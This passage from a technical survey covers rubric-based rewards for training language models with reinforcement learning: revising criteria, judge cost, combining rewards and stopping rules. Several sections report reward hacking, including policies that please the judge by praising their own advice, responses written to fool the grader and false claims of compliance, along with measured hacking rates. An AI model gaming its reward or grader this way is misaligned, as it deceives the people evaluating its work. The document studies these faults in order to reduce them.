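Their method therefore tests every proposed criterion on two pairs of responses. For the first pair, a model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it doesn't. This pair alone would favour the criterion, because the edit may damage a good response. For the second pair, the model writes the best response it can without meeting the criterion, then edits it so that it does. The system keeps the criterion only if a comparing model prefers the response that meets it in both pairs.

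One example asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime. A proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. Removing those steps from a response leaves a bare answer, so the first comparison supports the criterion. But when a response eliminates the wrong options in one sentence, splitting that reasoning into two steps doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion. The comparing model can still have the same biases as the proposer, so people should read a sample of the accepted criteria.

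### Moving scores, extra cost and the same judge

Revising the rubric also makes a rising or falling reward poor evidence of whether the policy is improving. If the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.85 after a revision, the policy may have become worse or the rubric may have become stricter. In *RARE*, every response had received full marks on the replaced criteria, while the average score on their flaw-based replacements was 82%. Such a shift doesn't distort individual GRPO updates, because GRPO compares only responses that the judge has graded against the same rubric.

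The researchers deal with this by testing on criteria that never change. Rezaei and colleagues used held-out human-written rubrics, and Tian and colleagues used twelve fixed measures of script quality. A developer can also save each version of the rubric and regrade a fixed set of old and new responses against all of them.

The extra computation varies a great deal between methods. In Ding and colleagues' runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, 500 steps took 33.9 hours with fixed rubrics, 42.7 hours with OnlineRubrics and 60.5 hours with their own method. *RARE* needed only 7.8% more calls to the judge and rubric writer than fixed rubrics, because it revises a rubric only when a criterion is saturated.

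None of this makes the judge more accurate. If a policy has learned to satisfy the judge by praising its own advice, the same trick may work on the new criteria too. Li and colleagues checked for familiar kinds of reward hacking without showing the checker which method had produced each response:

| Reward used in training | Hacking rate, writing | Hacking rate, role-play |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 6.1% |
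| Fixed rubrics (two methods) | 13.8–14.7% | 7.4–8.5% |
| Revised criteria (two methods) | 10.1–11.0% | 8.8–9.6% |
| *EvoRS* | 6.5% | 5.3% |

The two methods that revised only the criteria led to less reward hacking than fixed rubrics on writing tasks but more on role-play. *EvoRS* had the lowest rate on both, which suggests that penalties and other changes to the scoring can catch some reward hacking that new criteria miss.

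The final evaluation can also overstate the improvement if the grader shares the rubric writer's preferences. In *RARE*, GPT-5.4 wrote the first rubrics, revised them and graded the finished scripts. Tian and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 compare the scripts, and it also preferred those from the revised rubrics. Five doctoral students in computer science then compared 60 pairs without knowing which method had produced which script. Their majority votes favoured the revised rubrics in 38 pairs and the fixed ones in 13. This is the best evidence in these studies that people notice the improvement, though the students were not screenwriters.

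### Revision or a better fixed rubric

Instead of revising a rubric during training, a developer could spend the same money on improving it beforehand. In the closest test of this, Li and colleagues took the final reward system from *EvoRS* and used it, unchanged, from the start of a new run. The new policy scored 56.3 on WritingBench and 60.6 in role-play, compared with 57.0 and 65.7 when the system was revised during training. Although the final system reflected the problems found in the first run, using it from the start worked less well than revising it along the way, at least in role-play. It may have been too strict for an untrained policy, or it may have lacked earlier checks that the designer had removed.

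Tian and colleagues tested the effect of a single rubric revision. For each type of video, they stopped training when the rubric first changed, then continued from that point with either the old rubric or the new one. After 20 more steps, the policies trained with the new rubric scored 0.8 points higher on average. The gain was modest, but the two branches had the same starting weights and prompt order, so the rubric was the only planned difference.

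Two other comparisons kept the prompt-specific criteria fixed. Rezaei and colleagues added the same general requirements to every rubric, which lowered the AlpacaEval score from 46.4% to 44.4% and raised the Arena-Hard score from 52.4% to 53.8%. OnlineRubrics did better on both. Ding and colleagues tested RuscaRL, which shows the policy some of the criteria while it writes its training responses. RuscaRL did worse than ordinary training on the physicians' rubrics, scoring 8.9 and 8.2 for the two model sizes.

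Rezaei, Ding, Tian, Li and their colleagues did not include as baselines either Rubric Dropout or rubrics that had been attacked and repaired before training. They also didn't test whether a stronger judge with the original rubric would have produced the same improvement for the same money. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge greatly reduced false credit, so a developer should make that comparison before building a system that rewrites its own reward.

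## Choosing and combining reward signals

Before paying for a stronger judge or a revised rubric, a developer should check that a rubric suits the task at all. Three questions settle most cases:

1. Can a program check the answer? If so, use a checker.
2. If not, can someone list in advance what a good answer needs? If so, write a rubric.
3. If not, can people or a judge reliably tell which of two answers is better? If so, use comparisons.

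A checker comes first because it costs the least and, with good tests, is the hardest to exploit. Comparisons come last because a choice between two answers doesn't show why one was preferred. If none of the three signals is available, reinforcement learning has nothing usable to train on, and supervised fine-tuning on good examples is the better choice.

### A proof, a fever and a story

Suppose the task is to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. The question already states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to match. A program can check every step if the policy writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant, but the developer needs a rubric if the proof is in ordinary prose. Criteria that describe the textbook proof would fail a valid proof that takes another route, so it is safer to list faults, such as a step that doesn't follow or a missing case.

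No program can grade the whole reply to the parent's question about a feverish two-year-old, but doctors can list what the reply needs. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to label a criterion Essential when leaving it out "invalidates the response". By that definition, a reply that omits the warning signs should fail, yet it scored 0.74 under the weighted sum. A developer who takes the label literally needs a veto or a group of criteria that must all be met.

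For short fiction, a detailed list of required contents would produce formulaic stories, but readers can say which of two stories they prefer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used pairwise comparisons to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on short fiction. A frozen copy of the starting model compared every pair of stories in a group on one broad criterion at a time, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The researchers added a criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half the total weight.

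On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the new policy beat the starting model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a policy trained on scores from a fixed rubric. On a second writing benchmark, the two policies scored nearly the same, at 80.9 and 80.3. People preferred the new policy's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The two policies' training differed in both the format of the judgments and the schedule of criteria, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

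Most requests mix requirements of several kinds, so the three questions work better on each requirement than on the prompt as a whole:

| Task | A program checks | A judge checks | A comparison decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proof in prose | Any intermediate formula with a known value | Gaps and false steps | Which valid proof is clearer |
| Fever question | Whether any dose it gives is within the permitted range | Warning signs, fluids, no aspirin | Which safe reply is easier to follow |
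| 300-word story | The word count | Whether the bear and the beach matter to the plot | Which story is better |

### What developers report combining

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used all three kinds of evidence to train Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. Programs checked the model's mathematics, logic and code. For instruction-following, programs checked limits such as length, a judge assessed constraints that needed interpretation, and a further check screened for false claims of compliance. On open-ended requests, the model compared its own responses in pairs, guided by rubrics. Some rubrics expressed general values, some targeted reward hacking, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request.

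Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on preference data to judge responses. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge on prompts with checkable answers, expecting this to improve its judgment of other responses too. A single reward therefore drew on comparisons, rubrics and answer checks.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces a later Moonshot model that extended reinforcement learning to text and images together. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the projects that brought automatic checks to visual tasks such as reading text in images and counting objects.

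DeepSeek chose reward signals by type of task, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For reasoning and agent tasks, it scored outcomes with rules, rewarded keeping to one language, and penalized length. For general requests, a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment, graded each response against a rubric for that prompt. For Speciale, a variant trained only on reasoning, DeepSeek added a separate dataset and reward method for mathematical proofs.

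Some specialised models use only verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a reasoning model, unrelated to Kimi K2, that learned from nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Its developers chose RLVR partly to avoid the cost and complexity of RLHF.

| Model | Reward on checkable tasks | Reward on other tasks |
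|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Learned reward model | Learned reward model |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Automatic checks, after DPO | Preferences from a language-model judge, through DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Automatic checks | Learned reward models |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Automatic checks | Pairwise comparisons guided by rubrics |
| *K2-Think* (September 2025) | Automatic checks | None in reinforcement learning |
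| *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) | Automatic checks | Generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt |

These models' developers all described their training, and most of the models other than InstructGPT have published weights. Companies with closed models tend to reveal less about their current mixtures of reward signals. For example, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained on users' ratings but did not publish how much each signal counted.

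### Replacement within tasks, addition across them

Chen and colleagues divide the history of rubrics into phases. In their account, preference scores dominated until 2023, verifiable rewards then proved hard to apply to open-ended tasks, and the use of rubrics grew to cover those tasks. This matches the order in which researchers turned to each method, but it can suggest that each one replaced the one before.

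The table shows new methods replacing old ones only within particular kinds of task. General-purpose models mostly combined them. Automatic checks replaced learned reward models in mathematics and code, and between R1 and V3.2, DeepSeek also moved from conventional reward models to rubric-based grading for general requests. But rubrics did not replace the automatic checks, and Kimi K2's judge was still trained with preference data.

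### Rewards on different scales

Rewards for different tasks can differ in scale, which is a problem when they are combined. Suppose half the responses to a mathematics prompt score 1 and half score 0, while half the responses to a letter-writing prompt score 0.8 and half score 0.7. The standard GRPO formula gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both groups. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are ±0.5 for mathematics and ±0.05 for the letter, and the mathematics prompt has ten times the influence. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this imbalance, but it also enlarges meaningless differences between the letters' scores.

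The problem is worse when two rewards apply to the same response. Here a checker marks four answers and a reward model scores their style:

| Response | Check | Reward model | Plain sum | Sum after normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.26 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | +0.37 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | +0.26 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.37 |

The plain sum puts both wrong answers above both correct ones, because the reward model's scores vary more. GDPO, described in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), normalises each reward separately within the group. This puts B first but still ranks C, which is wrong, above A, which is correct. If correctness must come first, the style score should count only for correct answers.

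Scoring reward signals on the same range can make them easier to combine. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. A program scored the retrieved passages from 0 to 1, and a judge scored the rewritten query from 0 to 1 on four criteria drawn from experts' explanations. The reward was a weighted average of these scores. The experts graded only about 100 examples, and the researchers tested the rubric against held-out expert labels before training.

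With this reward, 44% of groups contained responses with different scores, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. Search results improved by up to 6.7%. The program counts a passage as useful only if it contains a known answer, although the paper presents the method as needing no reference answer for each query. The policy seems to have succeeded on most queries already, since only 18% of groups failed completely under the pass-or-fail reward. The finer scores may therefore have helped mainly by separating good rewrites from better ones.

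### The seesaw effect

Huang and colleagues saw performance drop when they trained on strict and creative tasks together. They call this the "seesaw effect" and suspect that the objectives conflict. Training on either kind of task changes the same parameters, so rewarding expansive storytelling may also make the policy worse at keeping to a 100-word limit.

Rubicon's remedy was to train in two stages, with different tasks and rewards in each. In the first stage, programs and static rubrics scored how well responses met the constraints. The second stage used reference answers and instance-specific rubrics. The prompts were filtered again between stages. The paper describes this schedule as a practical measure, not a definitive solution.

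For V3.2, DeepSeek instead merged reasoning, agent tasks and general requests into one training stage, because a model trained in stages can forget what it learned earlier. Rubicon's drop of 1.85 points on IFEval is consistent with some forgetting, though it is small enough to have other causes.

Unlike the other team, DeepSeek first trained a specialist model for each domain and used the specialists to generate training data for a single model. That model was only slightly weaker than the specialists, and the mixed stage closed the gap. A policy that already handles every domain may be less prone to the seesaw effect than one that has to learn them together. DeepSeek also found that the best KL penalty varied by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none sometimes worked best.

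No experiment has compared mixed and staged training on the same model and data. A developer can start with a mixed run and track each domain's score separately, since an average can hide losses in one domain behind gains in another. If that pattern persists, staged training or separate specialist models are worth trying.

### A program for some criteria, a judge for others

Yu and colleagues chose between program and judge for each criterion in a rubric. They worked with questions about images, where a program can often check the answer but not the observations behind it. Each response goes through these steps:

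1. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a position in the image. It can't see the correct value, so it can't copy it.
2. A program compares the extracted value with the correct one.
3. For any other criterion, the same language model acts as a judge and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. It can't see the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never stated it.
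4. The system combines the scores. A response gets nothing if it fails one Essential criterion or only partly meets two.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets and averaged its results over 15 benchmarks. The starting model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Answer check only | Rubric with programs and judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
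| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

The gains are modest, and the researchers used the same benchmarks to pick the best saved version of each policy. The paper's text describes the OpenMMR margin as the smallest, but it is the largest in the figures. The comparison also covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of using programs.

A separate test of the grader comes closer to doing so. The researchers wrote 250 faulty responses of each of four types and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit:

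| Faulty response | With programs | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The two graders were about equally accurate on ordinary responses, at 95.0% and 95.3%, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the programs' advantage. Even with the programs, nearly a fifth of the deliberate attacks succeeded.

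The system stretches similarity scores within each group because a text with one error and a text with ten can both score above 0.9. If every response passes a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. But a score of 0.5 also counts as partly meeting the criterion, so a response that comfortably passes two Essential criteria gets no reward if it has the lowest score in its group on both.

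### One kind of criterion at a time

Lan and colleagues sorted HealthBench's criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. They rewarded only one class in each pass through the data, which avoided adding up different kinds of criteria. They trained on 4,000 conversations and tested on the other 1,000, with five runs per setting.

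| Policy size | All criteria summed | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55.6 | 57.6 |
| 4 billion | 69.0 | 71.6 |
| 8 billion | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| 14 billion | 76.2 | 78.8 |

All four model sizes improved, but the paper reports inconsistent standard errors. It gives a range of 0.08 to 0.18 points, then 1.67 for the largest model. If 1.67 is right, that model's 2.6-point gain could be chance. The main experiments also used a Qwen judge to grade Qwen policies.

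Lan and colleagues attribute the gains partly to reward variance. Averaging several classes smooths out their differences, and the variance within a group was 0.10 for the sum, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a simple change in spread. They argue more convincingly that when only accuracy counts, a policy can't make up for errors by being more complete.

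The order of the classes mattered too. Before every pass, the researchers tried each class on part of the data and continued with the one that gave the best result. With 30% of the data, this raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 71.2 to 74.6 and lengthened training by about 30%. The search used every class equally often, so only the order changed. Anyone who uses this method should choose the order on prompts that are not in the final test.

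Alternating between rewards is risky in medicine, because a pass that rewards only communication would give a high score to a clear, friendly reply recommending aspirin for a two-year-old. Vetoes on dangerous advice should therefore stay active in every pass.

### What grading costs

The price of a judge limits how often a developer can use it. With 20,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, one pass requires 320,000 gradings. If each grading uses 3,000 tokens of input (the prompt, rubric and response) and 500 tokens of output, the pass uses 960 million input tokens and 160 million output tokens. The prices below are the ones Yang and colleagues list for the two judges in their study of Rubric Dropout.

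| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Input cost | Output cost | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 / $0.60 | $144 | $96 | $240 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 / $15 | $2,880 | $2,400 | $5,280 |

Comparing every pair of responses costs more. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so one pass takes 2.4 million comparisons per criterion. Even if each call used the same number of tokens, the cheaper judge would cost $1,800. Motwani and colleagues kept this affordable by using a small model as the judge.

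An audit needs far fewer gradings than training does. Suppose a run lasts 600 steps with 128 prompts per step, and the developer audits one response to each of 1,000 test prompts every 20 steps. Training with the cheaper judge costs about $920, and 30 audits with the expensive one add about $500. Training with the expensive judge would cost about $20,300.

Training and evaluation should use different judges even when cost is not a constraint, because the policy may have learned to exploit the training judge's errors. For training, the sensible choice is the cheapest judge that does well on a sample of responses that people have marked against the criteria, including some deliberately faulty ones.

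### Accepting or rejecting a run

The developer should write down the conditions for accepting a run before it starts, because a rising training score makes it tempting to continue. The gold score should come from a judge in another model family. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole gold curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the training score rises. Errors that change with the policy could make it fall, so a falling gold curve is a reason to read the responses as well as to stop the run.

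A stopping rule might end training when the gold score is more than one point below its best for three audits in a row, then restore the best-scoring saved version. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gold score peaked near step 240. With audits every 20 steps, this rule could have stopped training at step 300 at the earliest, halfway through the actual run. The best of many scores is partly due to luck, so the restored version needs a final test on new prompts.

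The gold score uses the same kind of criteria as training, so it can miss faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues exposed such faults with comparisons that didn't use the rubric. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a developer might require the trained policy to beat the starting model at least 55% of the time, according to judges from two model families.

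| Gold score | Comparison without the rubric | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Trained policy wins | Accept, if people agree and no other domain has fallen below its agreed limit |
| Rises | Trained policy loses | Reject, and revise the rubric |
| Rises, then falls | Best saved version wins | Accept that version on the same conditions |
| Never rises | Either result | Reject, and check the training judge against human marks |

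People should read a random sample of responses, along with those the judges disagree on, without knowing which policy produced each one. A small sample can reveal common faults, but rare ones may not appear in it. If a doctor finds no dangerous advice in 100 replies to parents, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
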